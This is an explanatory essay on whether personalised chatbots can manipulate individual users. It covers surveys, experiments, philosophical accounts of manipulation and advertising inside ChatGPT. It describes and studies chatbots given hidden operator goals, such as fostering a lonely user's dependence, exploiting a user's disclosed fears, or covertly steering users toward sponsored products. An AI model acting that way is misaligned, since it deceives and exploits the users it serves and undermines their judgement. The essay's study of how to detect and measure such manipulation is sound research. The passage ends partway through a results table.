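# Customised cognitive manipulation: can personalised AI shape how individual users think?

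## The claim and the terms needed to assess it

In customised cognitive manipulation, an AI system uses information about one person to manipulate how that person forms beliefs and preferences or makes decisions. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement, though philosophers disagree about the exact definition. The concern is mostly about chatbots, which can hold long private conversations with someone, record what that person says and adjust later replies to fit.

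In an invented example from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a user writes to a chatbot, "I feel so alone and I have no one to talk to." The chatbot has a profile of the user, and its operator has given it a hidden goal of making the user depend on it. It replies that it can be the one place the user comes to, "since I know you're really introverted". The researchers' experiment included a very similar query.

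The reply may contain nothing false, since the user may well be introverted and may have told the chatbot so. The problem is that the chatbot uses a detail the user shared for some other reason to give them a reason to prefer the chatbot to other people, which benefits the operator. It could just as easily have used the same detail to help the user, for instance by suggesting that they write to one old friend instead of going to a party.

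The claim at issue involves both customisation and manipulation, and either can occur without the other. Personalisation is any adjustment of a system's output, for any purpose, to what it holds or infers about the user. A chatbot that skips the basics of anatomy because the user is a nurse is personalising its answer, and this is harmless. Tailoring is personalisation done to make an attempt at influence work better on that person. It can also be harmless. A chatbot that openly argues for a flu vaccination, and picks the argument most relevant to a parent of small children, is still engaged in persuasion, which is an open attempt to change someone's mind with reasons or appeals that the person can recognise and assess. A chatbot that flatters every user in the same words may be manipulating them, but it isn't customising anything.

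"Customised cognitive manipulation" is a descriptive phrase. Searches of the web and of research papers found no settled use or origin for it, so the definition above is a working one. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses the related term "cognitive integrity" for the capacity to think and decide on one's own terms rather than under engineered influence. Gesnot (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, discusses a hypothetical AI that acts as a "cognitive engineer".

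The think tank illustrates its term with a fictional 14-year-old, Sophie, whose AI companion agrees with her, reinforces her beliefs and accommodates her emotional needs, without any intention to manipulate her. The working definition deliberately leaves out intention, because whether manipulation can be unintentional is disputed and should not be settled by definition at the start.

### How many people ask AI for personal advice

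The question matters more because people use chatbots for major personal decisions as well as for computer code and recipes. A language model, the program inside a modern chatbot, learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and companies then train it further to answer as an assistant. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,505 US adults from May 2026, in which 65% had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 29% said that a language model had played a role in a major financial decision, and 34% said the same of a career change.

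For personal advice in the narrower sense, the best recent source is *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It classes 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", a category that includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, one of which is amusing oneself. Some 38% of this group had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices, which gives a more useful figure of about 10% of internet-using adults (0.27 × 0.38). By the same calculation, about 5% had turned to AI when lonely. Rainie and Husser (2026) explain in the survey's methods document that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet-using adults and then reduced the sample to 4,031, matched to US adults on gender, age, race and education. Of those, 1,000 qualified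 as companion users and completed the full questionnaire, and the margin of error for their answers is 3.68 percentage points.

Other counts differ, largely because they measure different things. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites findings that 16% of US adults have used AI for social companionship, 24% have used chatbots for mental health, and an estimated 8% of UK adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In about 38,000 of them (6%), users asked what they specifically should do in their own lives. The share of users who ever ask for such guidance is presumably higher, because the sample included only one conversation per user.

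In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated. Among the companion users, 27% said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, and 6% said that it at times discourages them from talking with other people, which comes closest to the example of the lonely introvert. People may well not notice influence that bypasses their judgement, in which case the surveys undercount it, but a person can also feel manipulated by a clumsy compliment that changed nothing. Self-report therefore cannot establish how many users are manipulated, and most of the useful evidence comes from experiments.

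### The worry and the doubt

Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, puts the worry about as strongly as anyone, arguing that generative AI has changed persuasion entirely. People who see a billboard or meet a used-car salesman know about the profit motive and can walk away. Lachman asks what happens when the pitch is invisible, plays to one person's "unique fears and vanities", and comes in a voice that sounds like a trusted friend.

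The researcher Jacob Teeny makes a more economic version of the point in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*. He argues that AI has made it quick and cheap to find out what matters to a particular person and write something just for them, which used to be slow and expensive. Teeny calls this "the industrialization of influence", because each person can now "potentially" get a message as closely fitted to them as one from an individual seller with all the information possible. The framework he developed with Sandra Matz is partly a list of what researchers do not yet know.

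A sceptic can accept that tailoring is cheap and still doubt that it is effective. Shen and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, note in their review of earlier work that microtargeting (choosing among messages according to a person's recorded traits) has brought mixed gains over generic messages that were already persuasive. One of their own results also partly supports the sceptic. They asked four language models to read each participant's conversation with a chatbot and predict how far that participant's opinion would move. The most accurate model's predictions had a correlation of 0.460 with the real changes, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. When the researchers added the participant's demographic details and personality scores, the correlation fell slightly to 0.453. One of the other three models improved noticeably, and the remaining two hardly changed. If a profile adds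 so little to predictions of how far people's opinions will move, it is not obvious that it would help much in persuading them.

Someone who worries about personalised manipulation might argue, with some reason, that this result should not be given too much weight. The models could use the whole conversation, which may already reveal most of what a profile would add. Demographics and personality scores also reveal little compared with what a user confides over months.

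Sceptics also argue that people check what chatbots tell them, and two thirds of the users in Rainie and Anderson's survey said they compare it with other sources. This is reassuring about factual claims, but much less so when a chatbot offers to be a lonely user's confidant, because the user can't look up whether to accept.

### Five parts that can fail separately

Much of this disagreement comes from treating at least five separate claims as one. Lachman could be right about some of them and the sceptic right about others.

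1. Learning about the person. The system picks up something useful about this particular user. In the example it has a note that the user is introverted. The note could be wrong, or it could be true and still be no guide to what would sway them.

2. Gain from tailoring. Using that knowledge makes the influence stronger than the best untailored attempt. A plain "I'm always here for you" might have worked just as well on any lonely person, introverted or not.

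3. Getting round judgement. The influence does not work by giving the user reasons to weigh. If the user sees the remark about introversion for what it is, thinks it over and decides that a chatbot really is the better listener tonight, then this part has failed, whatever one thinks of the decision.

4. Persistence. The effect lasts, or builds up from one conversation to the next. Many things seem convincing at midnight and have gone by breakfast.

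5. Breadth. The change reaches how the person thinks, beyond one opinion. A user who comes to rate chatbots a little more highly has changed one opinion. A user who takes every dilemma to the chatbot first, and has stopped trusting their own reading of other people, has changed in a way that will affect opinions on subjects the chatbot never raised.

Evidence for one of these five parts is not evidence for the others. Suppose that, in an experiment, a chatbot changed people's minds about a tax by arguing openly and well. That would be an important finding about persuasion, but it would not support any of the five parts, except perhaps persistence if the researchers went back to the participants later.

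The full claim is also less probable than any of its five parts. If, for illustration, each part had a 70% chance of being true and the parts were independent, the full claim would have about a 17% chance (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). In practice the parts are not independent. A chatbot with a long memory is better able both to learn about a user and to return to the same theme week after week, so success at learning should make persistence more likely. A chatbot could also be harmful even if one part of the claim were false. If tailoring added nothing, for example, a chatbot could still manipulate lonely people with one script for all of them, which would be just as objectionable even though it would not be customised.

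The later sections cover these parts in the same order, except that the meaning of manipulation comes first, because nobody can test whether influence bypasses a person's judgement without defining what counts as bypassing it.

### Reading the experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant to a version of a chatbot. This spreads people who are lonely, stubborn or well informed roughly evenly across the groups, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot caused the difference. The control group uses the version without the feature being tested.

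Researchers usually create the versions through the system prompt, instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation and that the user does not normally see. Shen and colleagues wrote six system prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, a benign hidden aim or no hidden aim, and for each of these, one version used a profile of the participant and one did not.

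In a design like that, the control group determines which part of the claim the study tests. Comparing chatbots with and without a harmful aim, when neither has a user profile, shows the effect of the aim. Measuring what tailoring adds requires comparing chatbots that have the same harmful aim, with and without a profile. A study that compares tailored manipulation with an ordinary helpful chatbot combines the effects of the aim and the tailoring, so a large difference between its groups would not be evidence that the tailoring mattered.

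Studies report their results in different units. In many studies, people rate a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the difference is the belief shift. Others report the change in the share of people who hold a view or make a choice, in percentage points. A rise from 10% to 15% is five percentage points, but a 50% increase relative to where it started. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures the usual spread of answers in a group.

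Suppose the control group ends with an average rating of 50, the group that talked to the manipulative chatbot ends with 55, and ratings within each group have an SD of 25 points. The effect is 5 points on the 0–100 scale, or 0.2 SD (5 divided by 25). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of the second group lies above 50, compared with half of the control group, so the share of people who lean towards the statement is eight percentage points higher. The three figures are equally correct, but "eight points" sounds much bigger than "0.2".

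An effect size in SDs also depends on which SD is used. Dividing by the SD of the changes in rating, which was about 22 points in the data from Shen and colleagues, gives a different answer from dividing by the SD of the ratings themselves, and papers do both. Averaging the changes without regard to direction can also make an effect look huge. In the same study, that average was about 16 points, but some people's ratings went up and others' went down, and the median change was close to zero. Almost any conversation will shift some ratings, and so will asking people to place a slider twice, so only the difference from a control group measures the manipulation's effect.

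Finally, we can infer little about any one person from an average. A mean shift of 5 points could come from everybody moving by 5, or from one person in ten moving by 50 while the rest don't move at all. The difference matters a great deal for a claim about influence fitted to one individual, though it hardly matters for a billboard that shows everyone the same message.

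## What separates manipulation from persuasion

Most philosophers place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option, but they disagree about what it means to bypass someone's judgement. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of arguments. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his own plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Each could reasonably count as manipulation, but it is hard to say what threatening to sulk has in common with exaggerating.

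A hypothetical case helps compare the proposed answers. Dana once dropped out of university and has told a chatbot that she is terrified of failing again. She asks it whether to take an online bookkeeping course. Suppose for now that an employee of the chatbot company writes the replies, so that their author definitely has aims. The employee could recommend the course in three ways, each using only true statements.

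- In the plain version, the message tells Dana that the course covers the software she would need for the jobs she wants, that it takes six hours a week, and that she can retake any module she fails.
- In the fear version, it tells her that many of her competitors already have the certificate, that enrolment closes on Friday, and that people who drop out and then put off retraining often never go back. The employee picked these facts because they would frighten her.
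- In the commission version, the message is word for word the plain one, but the course provider pays the chatbot company for every enrolment, and Dana doesn't know.

### Five accounts of manipulation

The simplest definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, but this is too narrow or too broad depending on what "bypasses" means. It fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which an unnoticed "Drink Coke" makes viewers buy a drink without thinking. (Real subliminal advertising almost certainly does far less.) But if bypassing reason means preventing any deliberation, Irving doesn't manipulate Tonya, because none of his tactics stops her from thinking. If it means any non-rational influence, graphic films about texting while driving are manipulation. So is dressing up for an interview, since one good suit is poor evidence of what somebody is like on an ordinary day.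 We could exclude the road-safety films by counting some emotions as part of reason, but we would then need to know which emotions, and that was most of the original problem.

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle offered a way to tell manipulation from persuasion. On his account, beliefs should be true, desires should match what we have reason to want, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. A manipulator tries to move one of these "psychological levers" away from its ideal setting, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion.

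The relevant ideals are the manipulator's own. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* draws a parallel with lying. On a common view, a man who asserts what he thinks is false has lied even if it is true. Similarly, someone who stokes a fear he thinks is baseless is manipulating even if the danger is real. Other philosophers prefer objective standards, under which the test is whether the fear really is baseless.

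Noggle's early account doesn't easily explain nagging. A teenager who asks for a phone forty times need not give his parents any false belief or misplaced emotion. They give in because they are tired of being asked. Nagging fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. Pressure doesn't explain all manipulation either, because misdirection involves none, and most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as only one kind.

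Some therefore define manipulation as trickery or pressure, which covers the cases but doesn't explain why they belong together. In 2025 Noggle proposed that both work by causing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure makes people act against their own better judgement. That may not be true of all pressure, since parents who buy a phone to stop a child's pestering may be right that the quiet is worth it.

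A different account, the most influential in writing about digital technology, treats hiddenness as the defining feature of manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. A shopping app might learn when a user is usually tired and hold its offers until then. The user would see the offers but not the reason for their timing, and so couldn't allow for it. The account also clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

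Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that some manipulation also happens in the open. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he repeats lines like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" Janice feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike doesn't hide the guilt trip, and Janice may know exactly what he is doing. In another case, which Klenk takes from Moti Gorin, a man drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic and offers her drinks. He makes no secret of wanting her to relapse so that he will get the promotion.

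Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden can reply that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't, so manipulation can't be open. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes this position. The reply seems wrong in Janice's case. Mike didn't coerce her, because she could have gone to New York, but calling what he did persuasion doesn't explain what she might complain about.

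Klenk also objects that the hiddenness account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If a car buyer notices that the salesman is playing on his pride, the account implies that he wasn't manipulated, although the salesman did exactly what he does to everyone else. One could answer that deception works the same way, since a lie deceives nobody who sees through it. But we would still need a word for what the salesman was doing, and his conduct is at least as relevant to judging chatbots as the buyer's alertness.

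Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they may have to do so. Mike manipulates Janice if he would have used guilt whether or not it taught her anything about the dangers of New York. Klenk accepts that this broad definition covers a great deal of ordinary selling and much of what parents do with small children, but he does not treat "manipulative" as a criticism in itself. Anyone who wants to use the word only for objectionable influence will need a further test.

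### Where the accounts disagree about Dana

Dana's three messages come out as follows.

| Is it manipulation if manipulation is… | Plain version | Fear version | Commission version |
|---|---|---|---|
| influence that leaves out deliberation? | No | No | No |
| moving beliefs, desires or emotions from their ideals (Noggle)? | No | Yes, if the employee wants her more afraid than he thinks the facts warrant | Yes, if he thinks the course is wrong for her or counts on her believing the advice is neutral |
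| pressure short of coercion? | No | Yes, though mild | No |
| hidden influence that exploits a weakness (Susser and colleagues)? | No | Yes, unless she notices the appeal to her fear | Probably, if trusting the advice counts as a weakness |
| careless influence (Klenk)? | No, if he chose the message to show her reasons | Yes, if he would have sent it regardless of whether it showed her reasons | Yes, on the same condition |

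The fear version counts as manipulation on four of the five accounts, each time because it meets a different condition. Noggle's condition is the hardest to check. The deadline is real, and someone who tends to let deadlines pass perhaps ought to be a little worried. A kind and honest adviser who thought so could send Dana the same message without manipulating her.

The accounts differ more deeply on the commission version. Dana reads the same words as in the plain version and has the same thoughts about them, so an account based only on how a message affects the reader must treat the two alike. Only the sender's motives and what Dana knows of them have changed, so someone reading a transcript of a conversation, however carefully, can't always tell whether the user was manipulated.

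In a 2025 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, Shlomo Cohen gives up on defining manipulation by necessary and sufficient conditions. He argues that influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features it has and how strongly it has them. These features include exploiting a psychological vulnerability, lacking transparency, having effects that the target doesn't want, and departing from what one would expect in the situation. A message to Dana that combined the scare with the commission would then be a clearer case than either alone. This view seems the most useful for judging chatbots because researchers can measure the features separately and debate afterwards what counts as manipulation. It also makes the chatbot that told a lonely user it could be the one place they come to an easy case, because the chatbot used a known weakness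 to pursue a hidden aim, which its operator had chosen without regard to the user's reasons.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

No employee writes a chatbot's replies. The encyclopedia's entry describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones increase purchases, votes for a candidate or time on the platform. It could easily end up using guilt trips and false urgency that nobody chose. One can say that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that it does and so the algorithm doesn't manipulate. One can also compromise by saying that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or that it manipulates because its designers took too little care to prevent it.

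Human manipulation requires less intent than one might think. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what the manipulator wants and be reckless about the means. Kate Manne imagines Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan is plausibly manipulating them without ever consciously meaning to.

Two definitions written with AI in mind disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Ienca (2023), in *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation*, reserves "digital manipulation" for influence that somebody designed to bypass reason and to benefit the company, or a third party, at the user's expense. By that standard, an algorithm manipulates users only if its designers meant it to. Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, doesn't require intent and counts as manipulation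 any interaction with an AI system that changes what a user thinks or does, by subtle means and without the user's full awareness. Cheong adds that the effect may build up gradually and that one system can affect very many people at once. This definition could cover a case like one that Cheong cites, in which language models repeatedly suggested low-paid jobs for Mexican workers and secretarial work for women, presumably without anyone intending it.

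Cheong's definition covers cases that Ienca's misses, but "full awareness" is a very high standard. Someone who chats with a well-written assistant for a year may pick up better grammar without noticing. That is a subtle, cumulative change in behaviour, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues make more progress by splitting the problem into four criteria (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and asking how to measure each.

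A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise its reward, the score that training pushes it to increase. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through a person's state of mind. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. A system without one could still produce a manipulative message by chance if it behaved at random.

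By their definition, a system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. The system need not be conscious. One test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Suppose Dana tells the chatbot that she has stopped worrying about failure. If it then switches from scaring her to flattering her, and keeps changing tactics until she enrols, we can reasonably say that it is aiming to get her to enrol. Researchers have not agreed on a single test of this kind or on how much adaptation is enough. But without some such criterion, one accidental scare would count the same as a systematic pattern.

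Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure by asking them, because they may be wrong about the system, and asking whether they were influenced makes them more likely to say yes. It is also unclear what people must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. Almost nobody knows how a language model works internally, but that doesn't make its answer to a question about the weather manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) sensibly treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

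Harm is the hardest of the four criteria to establish. Saying that a chatbot harmed Dana means saying she would have been better off without it, which requires guessing how she would have changed anyway and judging what is better for her. But applying only the other three criteria can class too much as manipulation. For example, a program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn fastest has an incentive to change what they believe, and it needs that incentive to be useful.

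None of these criteria requires a chatbot to have a mind. If its messages reliably change in whatever way keeps enrolments high, Dana faces much the same influence as she would from a scheming salesman, and the company is responsible, as Carroll and colleagues insist. Klenk suspected in 2021 that machines could hardly avoid manipulating people, because most machines couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. That obstacle has largely gone, since current language models can explain in detail the reasons for and against a bookkeeping course, though whether they do depends on what their training rewards.

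### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

The difficulty about harm eases if we separate two kinds of it, as El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, do in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Outcome harm comes from what people go on to believe or do. Process harm is damage to their ability to decide for themselves, and it occurs even if the decision turns out well. (They use "persuasion" as an umbrella term that includes manipulation, whereas many philosophers treat the two as opposites.)

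Either kind of harm can occur without the other. A chatbot might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder, which is an outcome harm from an innocent process. Conversely, suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. The outcome is good, but it would have been better if he had found an honest way to help her.

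El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process, partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. They define an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to convince people, does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. The definition doesn't depend on intentions, so it applies to chatbots directly. The fear version of Dana's message probably qualifies. The commission version doesn't, unless keeping quiet about a commission counts as misrepresentation, so the definition seems too narrow for the cases where commercial chatbots are most worrying.

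They also report a widespread consensus that process harms are bad, which overstates how far philosophers agree. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that courtship often involves much manipulation that nobody should regret. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because it includes much of the tact that social life depends on, such as quietly soothing somebody's insecurities. These are fair points about friends and lovers, who manipulate each other in turn and can complain about it, but they are much less persuasive about a company whose product talks to millions of people, has a lot of information about each of them and reveals little about itself.

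### Is tailoring a mark of manipulation?

Even if process is what matters, tailoring need not be suspicious in itself. A manipulator has to know someone's weaknesses to exploit them, but good teachers and doctors also tailor what they say constantly. A teacher may explain fractions through football to a pupil who loves it, and a doctor planning an operation for a patient who lives alone should ask who will drive her home. El-Sayed and colleagues see "little inherent process harm in personalisation" and say that it can even be a duty. Someone with a history of burnout, for example, ought to hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to them. In their view, arguments in a language or jargon that the listener can't follow are not rational persuasion, however good they are, so honest persuasion requires at least some tailoring.

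Both messages to Dana are tailored. The plain one mentions the retakes because she is afraid of failing, and that fear makes the rule about retakes more relevant to her decision. It makes Friday's deadline more alarming but no more relevant. An adviser can therefore use the same personal detail to select either the reasons that matter most to a person or the facts that will move them most, and only the second use is suspect. A rough test is whether the adviser could explain the selection to the user without spoiling its effect. The adviser could tell Dana, "I mentioned the retakes because you were worried about failing," but saying "I mentioned the deadline because you panic easily" would spoil the effect.

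Some cases remain difficult. There is evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who knows that a patient is timid, and thinks the operation is clearly the best option, might mention only survival. One defence is that she has to present the figure somehow, and any choice will push the patient one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good answer, which is that everybody bumps into everybody on a crowded underground train, but that wouldn't excuse a passenger who used the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The surgeon could give both figures. She would still have to put one first, but the patient could at least correct for the order.

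Tailoring can nevertheless make manipulation worse. It may make manipulation more effective, which is a question for experiments, and it makes manipulation harder for anyone else to notice. A journalist or a competitor can object to an advertisement that everyone sees, but only Dana sees Dana's message. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who warns that companies may generate more personalised versions than even they can monitor.

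### What an experiment could observe

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them, and measures its effect by how far the user's beliefs shift. In an experiment, researchers know the hidden objective because they wrote it. But an open and honest argument can shift beliefs just as far, so researchers need evidence beyond the belief shift to tell whether the influence was manipulative.

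To assess hiddenness, researchers can ask participants what they think the chatbot was trying to achieve, preferably in their own words and before any question that mentions manipulation. To assess trickery, independent raters can check whether the chatbot's statements were true and relevant to the decision. Better still, researchers can have the chatbot recommend a good course to half of the participants and a poor one to the rest. If both groups enrol in the recommended course at the same rate, the chatbot's messages are not helping people respond to the reasons they have.

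Researchers should also be able to detect when a message exploits a weakness. If they measure fear of failure beforehand, a message that exploits it should influence fearful people more than others. That result wouldn't be conclusive, because the honest remark about retakes should have the same effect. They would also need to compare the fear version with the plain one among equally fearful people.

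After the conversation, researchers can tell participants about the chatbot's commission and how it chose its arguments, then ask whether they stand by their decisions. Carroll and colleagues suggest similarly asking users of recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media, whether they approve of a change in themselves after it has happened. If many participants reversed their decisions, that would be strong evidence that they had not decided on grounds they accept. Few reversals would be weaker evidence that they had, because a sufficiently thorough manipulator would also have changed what they approve of.

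Researchers can also observe the chatbot's aim without assuming anything about its inner life. They can keep the user's messages fixed and move the commission from one course to another. If the chatbot then recommends the course that now carries the commission, it is following the commission, whatever reasons it gives Dana.

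## How it differs from advertising, and where the law draws the line

Advertisers used personal data to influence people long before chatbots, and most countries tolerate much of it. If a chatbot that promotes a bookkeeping course to Dana is just another advertisement, the rules and habits people have developed for advertisements may be enough. The table compares four ways a company might reach her.

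| | Billboard | Microtargeted advert | Personalised feed | Conversational assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the message? | Everyone who passes | The audience the advertiser chose | Only Dana sees her selection, though others may see each post | Only Dana |
| Can she recognise the commercial purpose? | Yes | Usually, from a label | For labelled adverts, but not for the order of the posts | For a separate, labelled advert, but not for a promotion inside an answer |
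| Does it change in response to her? | No | From one advert to the next | With each tap or pause | With each reply |
| What has she disclosed? | Nothing | Mostly traces, such as purchases and page visits | Traces of what holds her attention | Whatever she has typed, including her fears |
| Can outsiders check it? | Easily | Partly, through public archives of adverts | With difficulty, using test accounts | They can test the model but can't see her conversations |

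An advertiser might guess from Dana's browsing that she worries about exams, but she has told the chatbot so and explained why. Because she has also asked it a question, its recommendation reaches her as advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, point out that people can scroll past sponsored search results or install an ad blocker. In a conversation, the model that answers the question also chooses the products and writes the comparison between them.

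Because conversations with a chatbot are private, users also lose the protection of public discussion. Many shoppers know why prices end in 99 because journalists have written about it, and *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023) argues that such discussion helps people resist manipulation. But chatbots are not inherently harder to audit than people, since the company can keep a transcript of every conversation and a researcher can put the same question to the same model a thousand times. The main obstacle for outsiders is that they lack access to the transcripts and the operator's instructions.

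### Nudges that adapt

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people without forbidding anything or changing the price. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges all its customers in the same way. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the term "hypernudge" for nudges that software tailors to each person using a constant supply of data about them. A delivery app, for example, might learn that one customer orders dessert whenever a discount has a countdown. It could show the countdown to that customer only, and try something else when the countdown stopped working.

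The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg makes a similar argument about conversation, using an idea from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target, turns the heating on or off and measures again. A chatbot with a goal could treat a person similarly. Suppose the operator wants Dana to enrol. The chatbot mentions the salary, and she replies that money isn't the problem and that she can't face another exam. It then stops mentioning the salary and tells her about the retakes. An advertiser might need weeks of clicks to discover that objection, if it ever did.

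A feedback loop does not guarantee control. A thermostat works because heating reliably warms a room, but nobody can predict as reliably how a sentence will affect a person. The feedback is also unreliable, since "thanks, that's helpful" may mean only that Dana is polite. Good tutors use the same loop when they watch a pupil's face and try another explanation. Rosenberg's argument gives a reason to expect that conversation could be a powerful means of influence, but experiments are needed to measure how powerful it is.

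Feeds already contain a slower feedback loop. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how systems that learn people's preferences also change them. If a feed shows Dana more videos about failure and she watches them, the system records a preference that it helped to create. Even the company may then find it hard to tell whether she already liked such videos or came to like them because the feed kept showing them to her.

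### How much of this is new?

Ienca argues that manipulation through AI is not different in kind from manipulation between people. Almost everything in the table's last column also describes a confidence trickster who courts a widow for her savings. He talks to her in private, hears her secrets, adjusts to her moods and hides what he wants. But Ienca accepts that digital systems are pervasive, automatic and opaque, and that these features may help their influence evade people's defences. That could make manipulation more common and more severe.

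The objection seems right about the mechanism, but differences of degree can still matter a great deal. The fall in cost that Teeny described could extend personal selling from cars and timeshares to a $7 ebook, and people may not be on their guard when so little is at stake. A thousand salesmen also differ in their scruples, and some would refuse to frighten an anxious customer. An operator who edits one system prompt changes how a chatbot treats all of its users at once. (This also gives a regulator one system to inspect instead of a thousand salesmen.)

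Tegan Cohen lists further differences, including that a machine can search enormous datasets for one person's weak points and that it doesn't get tired or discouraged. Stamina matters less in a conversation the user can close than in an app that keeps sending notifications. The datasets could matter more, if what works on other people is a good predictor of what will work on Dana.

So a weaker version of the novelty claim still holds. Chatbots could make an old and expensive kind of influence cheap, and bring it into a setting where people come for advice.

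### Advertising inside chatbots

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. They reached much of Europe that August, according to Kitson's *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries* (2026). By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, although subscribers to its more expensive plans don't see adverts. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. Google had already extended the adverts in AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, to desktop computers in May 2025.

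OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company labels adverts, keeps them visually separate from the chatbot's answers and doesn't let them influence those answers. It matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's reactions to earlier adverts. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and users can turn personalisation off. During the test, OpenAI showed no adverts to users it believed were under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) adds that a language model interprets the chat and picks out possible adverts. The advertiser therefore never sees what Dana confided, but a model may use it to select the advert she gets.

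An advert of this kind is closer to the table's second column than to its last. It draws on unusually intimate information, but it doesn't argue with Dana or adapt to her replies. That could change, since OpenAI suggested in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that users might soon be able to question an advert before deciding what to buy. Whoever answered those questions would be selling to Dana in conversation, although she would at least know that it was an advert.

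In the same document, OpenAI promises to put users' trust ahead of revenue and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It has a commercial reason to keep these promises, because people who stop trusting the answers may leave. But outsiders can't easily check whether it does, and the company could change its policy.

### Do people notice?

Salvi and colleagues tested what happens when a company mixes adverts with answers. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

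| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
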